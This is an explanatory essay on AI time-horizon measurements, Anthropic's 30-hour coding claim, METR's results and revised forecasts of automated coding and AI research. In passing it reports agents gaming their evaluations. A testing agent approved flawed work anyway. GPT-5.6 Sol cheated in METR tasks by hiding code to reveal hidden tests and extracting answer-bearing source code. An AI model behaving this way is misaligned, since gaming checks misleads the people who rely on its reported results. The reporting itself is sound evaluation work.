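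The company fixed this by turning on a version of the model with a million-token window but letting it use only 200,000 tokens. The model then stopped taking shortcuts, so it could do the work properly and had been skipping steps because it misjudged how much room it had left. A 30-hour run that filled sixteen ordinary windows would have approached the limit sixteen times, with a risk of shortcuts each time unless the harness prevented them.

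Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes and summaries to files without being told to and often checked its work as it went, both of which suited long jobs. According to Cognition's announcement, quoted in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025), the rebuilt Devin was twice as fast and scored 12% better on the company's tests of junior developers' work. Those gains came from the new model and the redesign together, and Cognition had been testing the model for only days when it launched.

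Anthropic built resets into its own harness to deal with the same problem. Each reset started a new agent with an empty context window and a written handover, because summarising the history had not been enough. The resets worked, but they took extra time and tokens, and anything missing from the handover was lost to the next agent. With Opus 4.5 the behaviour disappeared, and the resets became what Anthropic later called "dead weight".

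Models' poor assessment of their own work was a longer-lasting problem. In a test with Opus 4.5, an Anthropic engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced an app that looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. A harness with separate agents for planning, building and testing produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The testing agent was unreliable at first. It found real problems but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway, and the engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times. It still missed bugs in parts of the app that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

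## What the claim implied for forecasts of coding automation and what followed

Many forecasts of when AI will automate programming start from METR's time horizons, so it matters whether Anthropic's 30 hours were a time horizon. A 30-hour horizon would have been 13 times that of GPT-5, which had led since August 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. That August, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that a horizon of eight hours by then would have counted as very fast progress, and that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. A 30-hour horizon six weeks later would have been nearly four times as long as the one he described.

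If the 30 hours refer to run time, they have little bearing on forecasts of coding automation, because a harness can keep restarting agents for as long as someone pays for the tokens. Carlini's compiler agents ran for two weeks in early 2026, 11 times as long. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about 12 hours.

Anthropic told Axios that task complexity was doubling every six months. That rate is consistent with the 30-hour figure only if the figure measures how long the model ran. If complexity means how long a task takes a person, going from the 80 minutes that METR first estimated for Opus 4 to 30 hours would take more than two years at that rate, but Sonnet 4.5 came out four months after Opus 4.

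On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI forecasters post, the user tdko recalled that Opus 4 had reportedly worked for seven hours, but METR then measured its time horizon at only 80 minutes. tdko would not have been surprised by a strong score for Sonnet 4.5, but wrote that 30 hours "definitely isn't likely".

### The METR result and AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI companies automating coding and then AI research during 2027. The fast line on its chart of 80% time horizons reached four hours by the end of 2025. METR's 80% horizons were then about a fifth of its 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 30 hours would have meant an 80% horizon of five or six hours. Sonnet 4.5 would have passed the four-hour level three months early. Based on METR's actual result, its 80% horizon was probably 20 to 30 minutes, roughly a tenth of that level.

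This argument had already begun with GPT-5. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, another user called it strong evidence against the fast line. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that progress seemed slower than in that scenario, and said that his own median had already been later. But he said that the line was a simplified version of the original model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict that model's central path to superhuman coders in 2027.

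Cole Wyeth, who had doubted the 30-hour number, took Sonnet 4.5's 113-minute horizon as a sign that growth in horizons was levelling off, though he warned that this was one data point and that he might soon be wrong. Sonnet 4.5 was a mid-sized model, so its result was weak evidence about the frontier in either direction. Another commenter suggested that a larger Opus model might follow and roughly match GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 came out eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and METR put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, twice GPT-5's, so growth had not levelled off.

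### Four doublings from two hours to 30

The gap between METR's result and 30 hours can also be expressed as a delay. If horizons double every D months and start at h minutes, they reach 30 hours (1,800 minutes) after

D × log₂(1800/h) months

For Sonnet 4.5's 113 minutes, the logarithm is 3.99, or about four doublings. METR's long-run doubling time is about seven months. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days during 2025, close to the 131 days that METR estimated for recent models in January 2026. METR's latest estimate, from November 2026, is 3.6 months. Because trend lines follow the best models and Sonnet 4.5 was slightly behind GPT-5, the table also gives dates counted from GPT-5's release.

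| Doubling time | 30 hours, counting from Sonnet 4.5 | 30 hours, counting from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | January 2028 | October 2027 |
| 131 days | March 2027 | December 2026 |
| 3.6 months | December 2026 | September 2026 |

Counting doublings assumes that each one is about equally hard. That is reasonable between two and 30 hours, because the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30 minutes.

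### Horizons after Sonnet 4.5

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (interval 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks |

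METR had first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. When it added Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its existing tasks were that long.

Cheating further complicated METR's next measurement, its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

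METR then built a new suite of tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. Some coverage described this as a week's work, including Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), although 27 hours is about three and a half working days. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

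A time horizon close to 30 hours therefore arrived about 14 months after Anthropic's announcement. That timing matches both the 3.6-month pace counted from Sonnet 4.5 and the 131-day pace counted from GPT-5, so the date alone doesn't show which pace was right.

The number of hours is less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The November figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, and the date at which models reached a given horizon would move by more than four months. Counting the human testers' failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler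 could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which would also distort the doubling time.

### How forecasters revised

In its original paper, METR extrapolated the long-run trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Getting there from 27 hours takes 2.6 more doublings, which would be complete by about September 2027 at the recent pace, and by mid-2028 even at one doubling every seven months.

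Individual forecasts became outdated faster. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and she went higher in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later she called her forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

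Cotra changed her mind because of Opus 4.6, which had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's suite has 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

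So far, METR's figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast she withdrew than to the 100 hours she replaced it with. The comparison is not quite fair to her, because her new forecast referred to tasks like those in the old suite. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR about its benchmarks, says that developers mostly build tasks that models can't yet do but may manage in a year or two. A new suite can therefore give lower horizons than an old one for the same model.

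The AI Futures Project made a larger revision on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It relied most on a METR study of Anthropic's internal research, and little on time horizons. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

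All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the best human team in the world without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

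Outsiders can't check the main evidence for this revision. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did see it, whereas no independent body saw the evidence for the 30-hour run. But a forecast that moves by a year or more because of one uncertain estimate could move back just as easily.

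Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a similar conclusion from the public version of the study. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is roughly twice as fast as its fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

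Time horizons had never constrained these forecasts tightly. Kwa pointed out that the AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. There is little data on this parameter, and changing it alone can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's finding that Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of two hours, not 30, ruled out a sudden jump in September 2025 but was consistent with nearly all of that range.

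### From a long horizon to automated coding

Kwa argues that even if an agent had a 30-hour time horizon, a company could not hand it every programming task of up to 30 hours. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

Under METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and the same steepness as in the earlier calculation for Sonnet 4.5 (b = 0.94) would have an 80% horizon of about six hours and a 98% horizon of about 26 minutes. This is only an illustration, since newer models may have steeper or flatter curves and METR has too few tasks to measure 98% reliability.

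Kwa also argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A better agent may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways. If a programmer used to step in 10 times a day for six minutes each time and now steps in five times for 12 minutes each, the programmer has saved no time. To convert horizons into a speed-up, researchers would need detailed records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and coding by hand.

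Cotra's March post makes the best argument on the other side. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people routinely split projects that take months into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could assign the pieces to others, and together they might handle projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. But she thinks agents already have horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software such as a C compiler. Sonnet 4.5's chat application may be a milder case of this.

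Most work is less clearly specified, and METR's November update tested some of it. Developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier, according to Faisal. METR has too few judgement tasks to estimate a doubling time for them yet.

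Results from OpenAI show a similar gap in ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, describes how the company's staff use coding agents. Citing it, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours on OpenAI's real work, about what METR had found for Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier on much tidier tasks.

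In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues from such data that the well-known forecasts are far too optimistic. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, less than a hundredth of what *AI 2027* projected. He also compares these figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September 2026. But in November METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at only 50% success, so part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. Impossible tasks would also widen the gap, because if one in ten of the jobs that staff assign can't be done, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80%. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. Even so, these objections would have to explain a very large gap, and OpenAI acknowledges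 that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

Agents already produce a great deal of code at OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, says that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and contribute code faster than before. It also says that OpenAI has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

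*OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese-language article by 龙 on the same data, reports that agents' daily output on research and infrastructure code grew by about 198,000 tokens per researcher between January and August. At ten tokens a line, that would be nearly 20,000 more lines a day, which exceeds the length of Sonnet 4.5's entire chat application, although much of such output never ends up in a finished product.

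OpenAI's most quoted figure revives the confusion over the 30 hours, between how long an agent runs and how long its work would take a human. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents "now do three days work for every one its human researchers do". OpenAI calculated this by adding up how long its agents had run and dividing by eight-hour days, so the three days are run time rather than human task time.

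Agents can write most of a program while people still decide what to build and whether the result is good enough. At OpenAI, decisions about what to work on and when to stop made up only a small part of the agents' output. In observations from September, METR (2026) similarly called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, somewhat later than the AI Futures Project now expects one.
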